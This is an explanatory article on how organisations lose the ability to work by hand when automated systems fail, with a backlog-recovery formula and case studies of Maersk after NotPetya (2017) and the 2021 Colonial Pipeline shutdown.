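# Loss of manual fallback capacity in recovering from automated system outages

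## What a manual fallback is and how it is lost

A manual fallback is an organisation's way of continuing its work when the software it normally uses is unavailable. Nurses write on paper charts, dispatchers take notes by hand and pass them on by telephone, and engineers drive to a substation to throw a switch themselves. Most older organisations worked this way before they had the software, but they often learn how much of that ability they still have only when a system fails.

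Such failures are common enough that two were in the news in the first days of December 2026. *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage* (Solsaa, 2026) reported that emergency services in Vermont had lost the use of a key program. *'Cybersecurity incident' causes circuit court's paper-only switch* (Henderson, 2026) reported that the Cook County Circuit Court in Chicago had switched to paper and that court users should expect delays, which usually indicate that a fallback is working but more slowly than the normal system.

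### Outage, recovery and fallback capacity

An *outage* is a period in which a system is unavailable, whether because of an attack, an error or a decision to switch it off. The US *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) uses a narrower term, "disruption", for an unplanned event that leaves an information system inoperable for a length of time. "Outage" here includes deliberate shutdowns because they leave users in the same position, and because organisations often disconnect healthy computers to stop an attack from spreading. In February 2024, more than 100 Romanian hospitals received an order to disconnect from the internet while ransomware moved through a medical program (Tidy, 2026, *How 100 hospitals switched to pen and paper*).

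A *manual mode* is a way of doing the work with people, paper, telephones and hand-operated equipment instead of the usual software. *Fallback capacity* is how much of its normal output an organisation can sustain without the failed system, and for how long. The duration matters as much as the amount. A ward that charts on paper at nearly full speed for one night may struggle by the fourth day, when the staff are tired and the files are too thick to search. In their guide, Swanson and colleagues list manual processing among the standard ways to restore a disrupted service, but note that it is typically acceptable only for short disruptions. Planners can compare how long manual work can be sustained with what the guide calls the maximum tolerable downtime, the time a process can stop without significant harm to the organisation's mission.

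*Recovery* is the return to normal operation. It includes repairing the system and clearing the *backlog*, the work that arrived during the outage and went undone.

Accounts of outages often confuse the ability to do an organisation's work without the system with the ability to repair the system by hand. An organisation can have either one without the other. A hospital whose nurses are fluent on paper may employ nobody who can rebuild a server. A software company may have engineers who can restore its service in an afternoon, but no way to serve customers until they do. When technicians work through the night restarting computers one at a time, their effort does not show that the organisation could function in the meantime.

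Planners distinguish between continuing work during an outage and restoring the systems that failed. In the federal guide, a business continuity plan describes how an organisation will sustain its processes during and after a disruption, while a disaster recovery plan covers restoring information systems at another site. *Prepare to work without IT at all, warns UK cyber chief* (Griffin, 2025) reports that Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in October 2025 that every organisation should have a plan for operating without its IT and for rebuilding that IT "at pace".

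### What a manual mode needs

A manual fallback needs people who know the task, information they can read without the system, equipment they can work by hand, a rehearsed plan that somebody has the authority to start, and enough staff for the volume of work. A serious shortage of any one of these can limit the whole operation. They tend to disappear separately, over years, and often without anyone deciding to give up the fallback.

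A workforce loses knowledge of a task when experienced staff retire and nobody teaches their routines to the people who replace them. This is *deskilling*, and it also happens to an individual who stops practising. Butcher reports in *Without emails, junior traders had a horrible experience of forgotten processes* that some junior traders had to handle trade confirmations by fax during an outage of Microsoft's email program Outlook. A former head of currency trading at Deutsche Bank told her that faxed orders and confirmations used to be the norm. One trader in Hong Kong described checking option expiry dates two or three times, and said that some complex trades paused because no one wanted to fax the terms. One anonymous trader's account is thin evidence, but it illustrates deskilling well, because the fax machines still worked but the traders who had used them routinely belonged to an earlier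 generation. In the Romanian hospitals, by contrast, some doctors told Tidy that the country's relatively recent move to digital systems had made it easier to return to older methods.

If an organisation keeps information only in digital form, a system outage leaves staff unable to look up a patient's allergies, a parts list or the on-call engineer's telephone number. The decision to stop printing usually makes sense at the time, because printing costs money and printed copies go out of date. But the emergency plan itself may be on the failed server. Digital Watch's *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery* reports that the UK's cyber security centre urges companies to keep offline copies for this reason.

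Fallback equipment is easy to inventory, but also easy to remove for good. A designer who trusts the control software can save money by leaving out the handwheel or the panel of switches, and offices discard their forms and radios. Older software can also serve as a fallback and be lost in a similar way. Swanson and colleagues point out that a replaced system may still be valuable as a spare if its successor fails. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a payments firm that replaces a fixed set of rules for spotting suspicious transactions with a machine-learning model. If the firm then decommissions the old rules and keeps no other fallback, the model becomes what Shelby calls an irreducible dependency, meaning that the service cannot run without it.

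Plans go out of date less noticeably, because the document stays the same while the names, suppliers and software it refers to change. Exercises reveal these gaps, but they also take staff away from their work and may interrupt the service, so after several years without an outage a manager can cancel them and see no ill effect. Someone on duty at any hour must also have the authority to declare that the organisation is now working by hand, or staff will spend the first hours waiting for a person who does. For work that involves AI, *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) recommends that organisations specify in advance who may pause automated action and which operating mode applies during recovery.

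Manual fallback also depends on having enough people. Software lets a smaller staff do the same work, and an employer that cuts staff to the number the automated system needs also cuts how much work it can do by hand. Ten clerks who remember the paper method cannot do the work of forty. Even without job cuts, if demand triples while staffing stays level, the share of the work that staff could do by hand falls by two thirds. Shelby describes a firm that gives its first-line customer questions to an AI assistant and keeps a contact centre large enough to take over. This fallback works only while the centre stays that large, and the danger is that the firm will be tempted to shrink it because it looks like spare capacity on ordinary days.

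Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if it exists in the register but has no staff, competence or practice to support it. He writes about regulated financial firms in Britain, but his test would work equally well in a hospital or a port.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why a well-run firm might let its fallback decline. It measures a worker's skill as the share of a standard task load that the worker completes correctly without help, which is close to one person's fallback capacity. In each of two periods, the firm chooses how much work to route through the worker and how much to leave to an AI system that is better at it but sometimes fails. Involving the worker lowers output now but preserves skill for later. The firm is certain to lose some output now, but it benefits later only if the AI fails, and it loses the skill if the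 worker moves to another employer. A more reliable AI makes the fallback needed less often, which weakens the firm's reason to maintain it. Singh and colleagues also find an opposing force. Where workers choose employers partly for the skills a job will teach them, firms may keep workers involved in order to attract them. However, this motive favours more skilled workers, and a firm that relies on it may neglect those whose unaided work is weakest.

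### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of how automation undermines its human backup. Its examples come mainly from chemical and other process plants, with some from aircraft cockpits.

She argues that the designer regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong. These are the hard parts of the job. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and an understanding of the plant to diagnose the fault, and both fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around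 the target. Someone who has spent years only watching may have become inexperienced again. Takeovers also happen when conditions are abnormal, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

Operators who take over from an automated system also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has just been summoned by an alarm lacks that knowledge and must act on very little information. Constant monitoring cannot supply it, because vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Even well-practised staff may depend on computer displays that disappear in the emergency. Bainbridge endorsed a suggestion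 to wire the most important readings directly to the panel and leave the finer detail to software.

Bainbridge also saw that the damage might not appear until a generation later. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and she reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. A fallback can therefore pass its early tests and fail a later one, even if the plan stays the same. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

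She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators where that was impossible. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, and written procedures cannot cover every case, so she wanted operators trained in general strategies as well as fixed responses. Where a process is simple and cheap to shut down, she preferred an automatic shutdown to having operators attempt a difficult recovery.

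Not all of this applies to an office or a hospital ward. Bainbridge was concerned with takeovers that last seconds or minutes, and she observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. A company that loses its ordering system for a week has time to improvise, and its first shortage may be of staff rather than ideas. Her point that unused skills decay transfers most readily. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends it to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and adds that people who learn a job with such a program may never acquire the skill in the first place. The size of these losses has to be measured, since it cannot be derived from Bainbridge's argument.

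### The arithmetic of a backlog

Even a good manual mode leaves work undone, and the time needed to catch up can be much longer than the outage. Let *m* be the manual capacity as a share of normal demand, *T* the length of the outage, and *s* the spare capacity after repair, also as a share of normal demand. During each day of the outage a fraction 1 − *m* of a day's work goes undone, so the backlog at the moment of repair is (1 − *m*)*T* days of work. From then on the organisation can handle 1 + *s* days of work per day, but new work continues to arrive at a rate of 1. Only the difference, *s*, goes towards the backlog. The time to clear it is

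**(1 − *m*)*T* / *s***

A hypothetical company can do 60% of its work by hand (*m* = 0.6) and has 10% more capacity than it needs once the system is back (*s* = 0.1). During a ten-day outage, it builds up a backlog of 0.4 × 10 = 4 days of work. It then clears a tenth of a day's backlog each day, so catching up takes 40 days and normal service returns 50 days after the failure. The following catch-up times, in days, are for the same outage with other values of *m* and *s*.

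| Manual capacity | Spare capacity 0.05 | Spare capacity 0.1 | Spare capacity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140 | 70 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

In the formula, skill at working without the system raises *m*, while skill at repair shortens *T*. In the invented company, each day the engineers save on the repair shortens the catch-up by four days. A company with no spare capacity (*s* = 0) never clears its backlog, but spare capacity is easy to overlook because it has no role until the system is working again.

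The formula assumes that demand is steady and that no work is abandoned. In practice, customers cancel or go elsewhere, which shortens the queue but loses business, and some services, such as a seat on a flight that has left, cannot be delivered late. The formula also treats *m* as constant, but the average can be used if manual output varies during the outage. Staff who work on paper may also have to type the records into the system afterwards. If that takes a tenth of the effort of the original job, the invented company has another 0.6 days of work to do and needs 46 days instead of 40.

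The same calculation applies when an organisation stops a system on purpose, so fallback capacity matters for correcting faulty AI. As Shelby points out, an AI model can go on answering promptly while its answers get worse, so there may be no breakdown and somebody has to decide to stop the system. With *s* = 0.1, catching up after a ten-day stop takes ten days if people can do 90% of the work by hand, and a hundred days if they can do none of it. A manager facing the longer recovery has a strong reason to leave a faulty system running. In December 2025 the US cyber security agency CISA and eight partner agencies advised operators of critical infrastructure to set thresholds for switching back to non-AI systems and to plan how they would bypass or replace an AI system that fails. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* also warns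 that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would then need.

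## Maersk after NotPetya, 2017

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya disabled almost every Windows computer at the Danish company A.P. Møller-Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping line. Seven months later, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that volume had fallen by only 20% and that staff had handled the rest manually. Maersk's reports to investors confirm a 20% drop over two weeks. They do not show that staff handled the other 80% manually, because much of that cargo was already in the system before the attack or moved after the main software was running again.

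### What stopped and what kept going

NotPetya reached Maersk through MeDoc, a Ukrainian accounting program that foreign companies used to file local taxes. *Cyberattack* (Wesley, Dau and Roth, 2019), a teaching case compiled from published sources, describes how attackers hid the malware in a routine MeDoc update. Once inside a network, it spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March 2017 but many companies had not yet fixed. It could also enter patched machines with stolen passwords. It then encrypted each computer's disk and displayed a ransom demand, although victims had no working way to pay or to get their files back.

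NotPetya spread faster than people could respond. One large Ukrainian bank lost its whole network in 45 seconds. At Maersk's technology centre near London, administrators needed almost half an hour to understand what was happening. Wesley and colleagues report that disconnecting the global network took more than two hours. Adam Banks, who led the rebuild, put it at six to eight hours in a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). He said eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

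Senior administrators warned in 2016 that Maersk's old Windows software left it open to a crippling attack, and leadership approved upgrades. According to Wesley and colleagues, the administrators, whose bonuses depended on keeping the existing systems running, never installed them. The upgrades would have blocked one of the two ways NotPetya spread, but probably not the other, which used stolen passwords.

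Maersk's ships kept sailing. Most were not connected to the company network at the time, and they had procedures for working independently in emergencies. In its first notice to customers, which appeared in The Loadstar's *Fear of cyber attack outweighs investment in security along the supply chain*, Maersk promised that ships would make most of their port calls and unload cargo in transit as planned.

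The failures were on land, in three businesses: Maersk Line, which runs the ships; APM Terminals, which then ran 76 port terminals; and Damco, which arranges transport for other companies. Customers could not book space or get a price. Email and office telephones stopped working, and some terminals could not open their gates to trucks. Maersk Line's commercial chief, Vincent Clerc, told Jensen that the company also had trouble processing orders it had accepted just before the systems went down (*Maersk Unable to Process Orders after Cyber Attack*, 2017).

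### Bookings and terminals without the system

Maersk's customers normally placed 90% of their orders online. On 28 June, the day after the attack, staff took orders manually through whatever channels they could find. Later that day Maersk began accepting bookings again through INTTRA, an industry booking portal outside its own network, and warned that confirmations would be slow (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2017, *Maersk Booking System Back In Action after Cyber Attack*).

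Much of the improvised work relied on other companies' software. Employees coordinated through WhatsApp on their own phones and posted news on Twitter. They identified shipments with sticky notes and tracked them in Excel. One truck driver received an email about the attack from a Gmail account, but it didn't include a reopening date for his port. This was a manual mode in that people did work Maersk's systems normally did, but they would have had much less to work with if the mobile networks or the public internet had also failed.

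Some tasks were hard to do without the usual systems. A terminal needs a load list, which shows the containers to put on a ship, and a bay plan, which shows each container's position on board. Without them, a crane driver cannot tell which container to lift first. MSC, Maersk's partner line, told customers in its *Customer Update* (2017) that the two companies had found other ways to exchange these files, with little effect on arrival times. Pricing took longer to restore. The online form for short-term quotes came back only in late July, and Maersk then asked customers to resubmit their earlier requests because it was concentrating on new ones. Clerc later said that Maersk could not take its usual part in the spot market in July and early August, when prices were high.

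Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* lists 17 affected terminals, where conditions varied widely. At Elizabeth, New Jersey, which handled about 3,000 trucks a day, more than 800 trucks queued for over a mile on the first morning until police sent the drivers away. Maersk's Los Angeles terminal closed from 27 June to 1 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). At the Maersk-run terminal near Mumbai, workers tried to clear containers by hand, and the port's chairman said capacity had dropped to a third (Jadhav and Rocha, 2017, *India's Largest Box Port Hit by Cyber Attack*).

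By the morning of 30 June almost all the ports were operating, though APM Terminals' *Cyber-attack update* (2017) listed six that had just resumed work at reduced productivity. Maersk's chief executive, Søren Skou, told investors in August that affected terminals had been unable to move cargo for up to two days. In November he gave the figure as three to five days for a number of them, which fits the Los Angeles dates better.

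Maersk's two Rotterdam terminals offer the most useful comparison because their equipment was very different. The newer one, Maasvlakte II, was fully automated and served as a model for the group, but its cranes stood idle. The older terminal's cranes did not depend on the failed systems, so staff could handle containers manually, and it partly reopened on the afternoon of Friday 30 June, according to DutchNews.nl's *Smart port in Rotterdam confounded by cyber attack* (2017). The automated terminal reopened its gate in early July and expected to start working ships again on 6 July, nine days after the attack, according to Port Strategy's *APMT terminals re-open after cyber crash*.

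The two terminals had the same owner, were in the same port and were hit by the same malware, so the difference in equipment is the most likely reason for the gap of about six days. But the older terminal was not working normally either. APM Terminals described its productivity as limited on 30 June, and four weeks later Maersk and MSC began diverting four transatlantic sailings to a competitor's terminal. Offshore Energy's *2M Partners Divert Ships from APMTR* quotes a notice that attributed the diversions to several weeks of delays at the older terminal but did not identify the cause of the delays.

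### Rebuilding from one surviving copy

Maersk followed good practice by keeping offline backups of its data, which it refreshed every few days, but it had no offline copy of its domain controllers. These servers store the records of an organisation's users and computers in Microsoft's Active Directory, check each login and control what each user may open. Until Maersk recovered Active Directory, its restored files and programs would have had no way to check who was entitled to use them.

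Maersk had about 150 domain controllers around the world, and each could serve as a backup for the rest. This arrangement protects well against a fire or a broken disk in one office, but it gave no protection against malware that could reach all of them over the network within minutes. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in which one fault disables a system and its backups together because they share a component.

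The recovery team had to search for a surviving controller without the company's email or telephones. The staff contact list was in the personnel database, which was also unavailable, so the team depended on whatever private numbers and addresses people had. Banks added that the index to the data backups was on an infected server. Staff at one site after another reported that their controller was gone, until the team found one that a power cut had disconnected before the malware could reach it.

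Accounts differ on the location of the server that held the last copy of the data. Wesley and colleagues place it in Ghana, where they say the connection was too slow to send the data and might have exposed the copy to infection. In their account, nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa, so an employee carried the drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague who flew to London. Banks said that the server was in Lagos, Nigeria, where the power had been off for 48 hours, and that Maersk's corporate jet collected the drive and the local administrator. Banks was in charge of the recovery but was speaking eight years later, while Wesley and colleagues wrote two years after the attack, from other people's reports. Since the drive left from Nigeria in both versions, one of them may have confused the handover location with the server's location.

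Banks estimated that the drive saved up to four weeks. Maersk would not have needed luck if it had kept an offline copy of one controller's records. Banks also chose to rebuild the infected machines from scratch instead of waiting for a way to clean them, which he thought saved another eight to ten days. Microsoft had managed to break the encryption, but only one machine at a time. By his count, 10,000 people from the consultancy Deloitte and from IBM joined his own staff of 2,000, and sales teams learned to set up PCs so that the engineers could do other work. When shops ran out of USB sticks, the team sent the software over the consultants' networks to their local offices and copied it there. Customers offered office space and laptops. Few organisations could call on so much help, and it shortened the outage but did not increase the amount of cargo Maersk could handle by hand in the meantime.

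### Conflicting figures for time and cost

Published recovery times range from ten days to three months, mostly because people counted different things. Snabe's figures come from Ti Insight's account of his Davos appearance, and Skou's come from Maersk's *Q2 2017 Earnings Call Transcript* (2017). The five-week figure comes from Deloitte's description of its own work.

| Who | Time | What was working by then |
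|---|---|---|
| Snabe, January 2018 | 10 days | 4,000 new servers, 45,000 new PCs and 2,500 applications |
| Skou, August 2017 | 2 weeks | Most applications; cargo volume back to normal |
| Deloitte | 5 weeks | Core IT, including more than 60,000 laptops and an upgrade to Windows 10 |
| Banks, 2025 | 3 months | The whole business |

These can all be true as successive stages. A letter to customers dated 25 July, which Wesley and colleagues reprint, fits between the second and third rows. According to the letter, most global applications were running, but some local invoicing was not, and manual processing was still causing problems in certain places. Snabe's count of 4,000 servers is harder to accept, because Deloitte says its team checked the security of all new servers and processed just over 1,200 in ten days. The two may have counted different ten-day periods, or Snabe may have included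 servers that had not yet passed the checks.

The cost figures are harder to reconcile. In August 2017 Maersk estimated a loss of $200–300 million, and in November it narrowed this to $250–300 million and said the loss was near the top of that range. The figure is a reduction in operating profit after tax that combines revenue lost in July, extra operating expenses and the cost of rebuilding the IT. Skou's estimate in Maersk's *Q3 2017 Earnings Call Transcript* (2017) allows a rough check. Maersk Line made $211 million in the third quarter, and he thought it would have made $450–500 million without the attack, a difference of $239–289 million.

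Banks estimated that the attack and recovery cost $700 million, excluding lost revenue. That is more than twice Maersk's figure, even though Maersk's figure includes lost revenue. Tax, equipment spending that accountants spread over several years, or security work that continued after 2017 might explain part of the gap, but without a breakdown these are guesses. The figures Maersk gave its shareholders are better evidence of the damage in 2017. Deloitte's later page *Delivering sustainable transformation* describes the $300 million as a revenue loss, which contradicts Maersk's own explanation.

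### How much people did by hand

Snabe said at Davos, "We handled the 80% of the volume manually". Skou had already told investors that Maersk Line normally loaded about 210,000 FFE (forty-foot equivalent units) a week.

| Week in 2017 | FFE loaded | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June to 2 July | 212,000 | 101% |
| 3 to 9 July | 160,000 | 76% |
| 10 to 16 July | 180,000 | 86% |
| 17 to 23 July | 200,000 | 95% |

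Loadings averaged 81% of normal from 3 to 16 July, so a 20% drop is accurate for those two weeks. Wesley and colleagues repeat the figure without giving a period, which makes the loss look much larger than it was. Skou estimated the lost business at about 70,000 FFE, and the quarterly results support his estimate. Offshore Energy's *Maersk Line Books USD 220 Mn Profit in Q3* reports 2.632 million FFE for the third quarter, against 2.698 million a year earlier. Adding back 70,000 makes the two quarters almost equal, and Skou said in November that volumes would have been flat without the attack. All these numbers come from Maersk, but they are consistent, and executives have good reason to be careful about what they tell investors.

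The same figures do not support the word "manually". The attack came on the Tuesday of the first week in the table, and that week was slightly better than normal, which Skou attributed to the amount of cargo already in the system. Customers had booked that cargo by computer before the attack, and Maersk was able to verify and keep the bookings, according to Shapiro's *Maersk and APM Terminals Close to Resuming Normal Operations* (2017). The week of 10 July began after Snabe's ten days without IT had ended. Only the week of 3 July, at 76%, comes close to a test of manual work, and even then the INTTRA portal was taking orders and Maersk was restoring its own core systems. According to Maritime Professional's *Maersk Expects Client Business Back to Normal by Monday* (2017), Clerc had told Reuters on 30 June that the systems for running ships and terminals would come first.

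Maersk has not published the share of its work that staff did by hand, so 0.8 would be too generous a value for manual capacity in the backlog formula. The closest figure to a direct measurement is one official's estimate, on one morning, that the Mumbai terminal was working at a third of its normal capacity.

The volume figures also leave out the cost of catching up. Customers who could not wait moved their cargo to other lines or sent it by air, which shortened Maersk's backlog. Maersk hired extra ships for the cargo that stayed. Its fleet capacity in the third quarter was 10.7% larger than a year earlier, and Skou attributed a quarter of the increase to cleaning up after the attack. Loadings had recovered within a month, but costs and reliability took at least half a year to return to normal. In November, Maersk's operations chief, Søren Toft, did not expect normal performance until the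 first quarter of 2018.

After the attack, Maersk's ships still sailed, its older Rotterdam terminal moved containers, and staff found ways to take orders within a day. The automated terminal could not load or unload a ship for nine days. Deloitte, which sold Maersk both the recovery work and the security programme that followed, later wrote that without technology the company's ships, terminals and warehouses "were nothing". That is close to the truth for the automated terminal but too strong for Maersk as a whole.

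Maersk may also have been lucky that it had modernised so little. In the *Annual Magazine 2017/18* (2018), Snabe complained that the processes underlying container shipping "remain largely manual, paper-based", and he promised to digitise them. So in June 2017 many employees probably still knew how to move a container with documents and telephone calls. If Maersk digitised those processes, it would have less of that knowledge to draw on.

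The outage was also short enough that the company could rely on existing bookings through the first week. If the last domain controller had been running when the malware arrived, Banks's estimate implies that rebuilding would have taken up to four weeks longer. Staff would then have had to find new cargo, price it and plan its loading with few of their usual tools, while their customers were already trying other shipping lines.

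## The Colonial Pipeline shutdown, 2021

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut down its entire pipeline after an employee found ransomware on the company's office computers. As far as investigators could later tell, the attackers had never reached the pipeline itself. It stayed shut for more than five days, though workers ran some of the smaller lines by hand and delivered roughly a tenth of the normal volume. A federal regulator later accused the company of preparing too little for manual operation.

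### How controllers run the pipeline

The Colonial Pipeline has more than 5,500 miles of pipe between Houston and New York Harbor and normally moves about 100 million gallons of gasoline, diesel and jet fuel a day. According to S&P Global, Line 1 carries gasoline and Line 2 carries distillates, such as diesel, to Greensboro, North Carolina. Lines 3 and 4 take fuel north from there. Smaller branches, called laterals, connect the main lines to local terminals, where tanker trucks fill up.

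Controllers run all this from a control room through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software that collects readings from instruments along the route and sends commands to pumps and valves. A controller can start a pump several states away and watch how the pressure responds. To do this by hand, the company needs somebody at each station to read the gauges and operate the equipment, and somebody else to coordinate the stations by telephone. Without that coordination, one station might close a valve while the pumps behind it are still running, which can raise the pressure dangerously.

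SCADA is part of a company's *operational technology* (OT), the systems that control physical equipment. Its *information technology* (IT) handles office and business work. Colonial moves fuel that belongs to its customers, called shippers, and sends different batches one after another through the same pipe. Shippers "nominate" the amounts they want to send, and Colonial's IT included the software that turns those requests into a schedule, tracks the stock in the tanks and produces the tickets for billing. If that software fails, controllers can still push fuel through the pipe, but they have trouble knowing whose fuel is arriving and where it should go.

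### Why Colonial stopped the pipeline

Attackers from a criminal group called DarkSide got in through an old remote-access account that Colonial no longer meant to use and that needed only a password. They copied almost 100 gigabytes of data in two hours, then encrypted computers on the IT network. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told Congress in a written statement that an employee found the ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. The control-room supervisor ordered a shutdown, and by 6:10 a.m. staff had confirmed that the whole pipeline was down.

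Blount explained the decision at a Senate hearing on 8 June 2021, the transcript of which was published as *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022). He said that even a one percent chance that the attackers had reached the OT network justified a shutdown. Colonial could not rule that out on the first morning, and he thought finding out had probably taken days. By the time of the hearing, Mandiant, the security firm Colonial had hired, had found no evidence of DarkSide in the OT systems. Colonial was also unsure at first whether the attack was only digital, so it sent people to look for physical damage. They drove more than 29,000 miles along the route and found none.

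Other accounts focus on billing. In *Colonial Pipeline not likely to pay millions in ransom demanded by hackers*, a CNN report published by KEYT, three people briefed on the matter said the company halted operations because the attack had compromised its billing system and it feared it could not work out what to charge for the fuel. One person familiar with the response said billing was central to running the pipeline. Sources of the security journalist Kim Zetter similarly warned that losing the automated ticketing system could delay the restart, The Stack reported. Blount denied that Colonial had shut down simply because it could not bill (Hulsey, 2021).

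The speed of the shutdown favours Blount's account. A control-room supervisor who orders a stop about an hour after the discovery of a ransom note is more likely to be following a safety rule than protecting revenue. Blount said that Colonial trains its staff to stop work when they see a threat they do not understand. The recovery also counts against the billing explanation, at least in its simplest form. By the week of the hearing, Colonial had been moving fuel at normal levels for about three weeks, but it was still restoring seven finance systems it lost on 7 May. Blount did not say what those systems did, so the ticketing software may have returned earlier.

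The billing reports may still explain part of the delay. Blount told the senators that in the first week his staff concentrated on the critical IT systems they needed to restart safely. Even if Colonial stopped the pipeline because it feared for the OT network, its dependence on IT helps to explain why the shutdown lasted for days. An organisation can separate its control system from its office network, as security advisers recommend, and still be unable to operate for long without the office network.

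### What staff moved by hand

Colonial Pipeline's *Media Statement Update* collects the regular updates the company published during the shutdown, which show how much of the system was running and when.

| May 2021 | State of the pipeline |
|---|---|
| 7 | Whole system stopped |
| 9, evening | Lines 1 to 4 still stopped; some laterals running |
| 10, evening | Line 4 under manual control for as long as existing stocks last |
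| 11, evening | More laterals under manual control; 41 million gallons delivered since the shutdown |
| 12, 5 p.m. | General restart begins |
| 13, afternoon | Whole system restarted, with deliveries to every market |
| 17, evening | Normal volumes |

The delivery figure measures manual capacity better than anything Maersk released. In the four and a half days up to the evening of 11 May, Colonial would normally have moved about 450 million gallons. It delivered 41 million, or about 9%. Most of that probably came in the second half of the period, since the company first reported working laterals on the evening of 9 May. If staff delivered all of it in the following 48 hours, they averaged about 20% of normal, which is an upper limit because some laterals may have started before the announcement. The 41 million gallons may also include fuel that did not move under manual control, since Colonial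 described only some of the lines as operating "manually".

These deliveries could not have continued for long, and Colonial described manual control of Line 4 as temporary. Lines 1 and 2, which bring fuel from the Gulf Coast refineries, were not running, so workers were emptying storage tanks that were not being refilled from the south. After consulting the Department of Energy, Colonial gave priority to places that were running short or had no other pipeline. Deliveries reached Atlanta, Charlotte, Baltimore and several other markets. Even a small share of normal supply could matter a great deal to a hospital or an airport at the end of a lateral. Blount said that ambulances and other emergency services were his main concern on the first day.

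Colonial also used field workers to keep the stopped pipeline ready to restart. It held the fuel in the pipes under pressure so that service could resume faster, and workers read the gauges directly, which Blount called "the old-school way of watching pipeline pressures". More than 50 people walked and drove about 5,000 miles of the route each day, and the company flew extra patrols. This work delivered no fuel, but it probably shortened the recovery, because an empty or damaged line would have taken longer to bring back.

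### Why Colonial did not run the main lines by hand

Senator Josh Hawley asked Blount whether Colonial could operate the pipeline manually after an attack on its IT, as it presumably had before modern computers. Blount replied that Colonial had run small portions manually to ease the shortage. He had also discussed running the whole system that way with the operations team, which said that repairing the critical IT systems would be quicker.

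In the official transcript of this answer, Blount says it would be quicker to correct the IT systems needed to get the pipeline up "and operate it manually", as if the repairs were a step towards manual operation. Press reports of the hearing have "than operate it manually". The press version is almost certainly right, because "quicker" needs a comparison and because Colonial did not run the whole system by hand once it had repaired its IT.

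Blount then gave a reason for doubting that the option would last:

- Many of the people who had run Colonial and similar infrastructure by hand "are retiring or they are gone".
- The last members of that generation were still at the company, and they had made the manual work in May possible.

Blount was describing the dependence on former manual operators that had worried Bainbridge in 1983. This was one executive's answer to one question, and he gave no figures for how many such workers remained or how many Colonial would need. But he had little to gain from saying something that made his company look less prepared. He also told Hawley that there was "no question" Colonial would look at its capability for manual operation in future.

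Employees also had little practice restarting the pipeline. Blount had learned only that week that the entire pipeline had never been down before, except for a couple of hours around the turn of the year 2000, when companies feared that computers would misread the date. Hurricanes had occasionally closed parts of it, so some employees had probably restarted a section, but hardly anyone could have restarted the whole system before, with or without SCADA.

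The operations team's judgement looks sound for an outage that lasted less than a week. Organising crews for every pump station on Lines 1 and 2 would have taken time, and the repairs might have been finished before the crews could start. The crews would also have been running a high-pressure fuel line together for the first time. But whether manual operation was worthwhile depended on how long the repair would take, which the team could not know on the first day. Blount said that searching the backups alone took days, and that Colonial was fortunate to have good ones. If the attackers had damaged the backups or got into SCADA, the repair might have taken weeks. Manual operation of the main lines would then have been worth the slow start, but the company would have begun organising it several days late, and the group of people who knew how to do it was shrinking.

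Paying the ransom was another attempt to shorten the repair. Blount decided to negotiate on the first evening, and Colonial paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin the next day. The Justice Department later recovered a large part of it. In return, DarkSide supplied a tool to unlock the files, but it was so slow that Colonial kept restoring from its own backups, according to a person familiar with the work cited in Fortune (2021). Blount said the tool worked, though not perfectly. He had wanted every available option because he could not yet see how badly the attack had damaged the network. A company that can sustain only a tenth of its output by hand has a strong motive to pay, since it and its customers lose nearly a full day of normal deliveries for each extra day of repair.

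### Restarting on an old schedule

Colonial restarted the pipeline on 12 May. Argus Media's *Colonial says pipeline restart underway* (2021) reported that the company still lacked its nomination, scheduling and inventory systems. It followed the schedules in force at the time of the shutdown and refused any changes because it could not process them. The automated links to the terminals were also down, so staff telephoned instead. Colonial also relaxed its rules for keeping certain grades of gasoline apart, which left fewer grades to track separately.

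The office was working manually, while controllers again had computers to run the pumps. This arrangement moved far more fuel than the hand-operated laterals had. Within a day of the restart Colonial was delivering to every market, and after five days it reported normal volumes, although it did not say which business systems had returned by then. Freezing the schedule worked because most of the decisions in it were only a few days old, much as Maersk could operate for a week on bookings it had taken before its own attack. After a month, the frozen schedule would have matched shippers' needs much less closely.

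Colonial did not use this arrangement on 8 or 9 May, even though it was easy. The main obstacle was probably uncertainty about the OT network, which telephones and old schedules could not resolve. On 10 May the company said that it had to make sure it could bring each system back safely, and that this took time. A faster way to confirm that SCADA was clean might have shortened the shutdown more than greater skill in manual operation.

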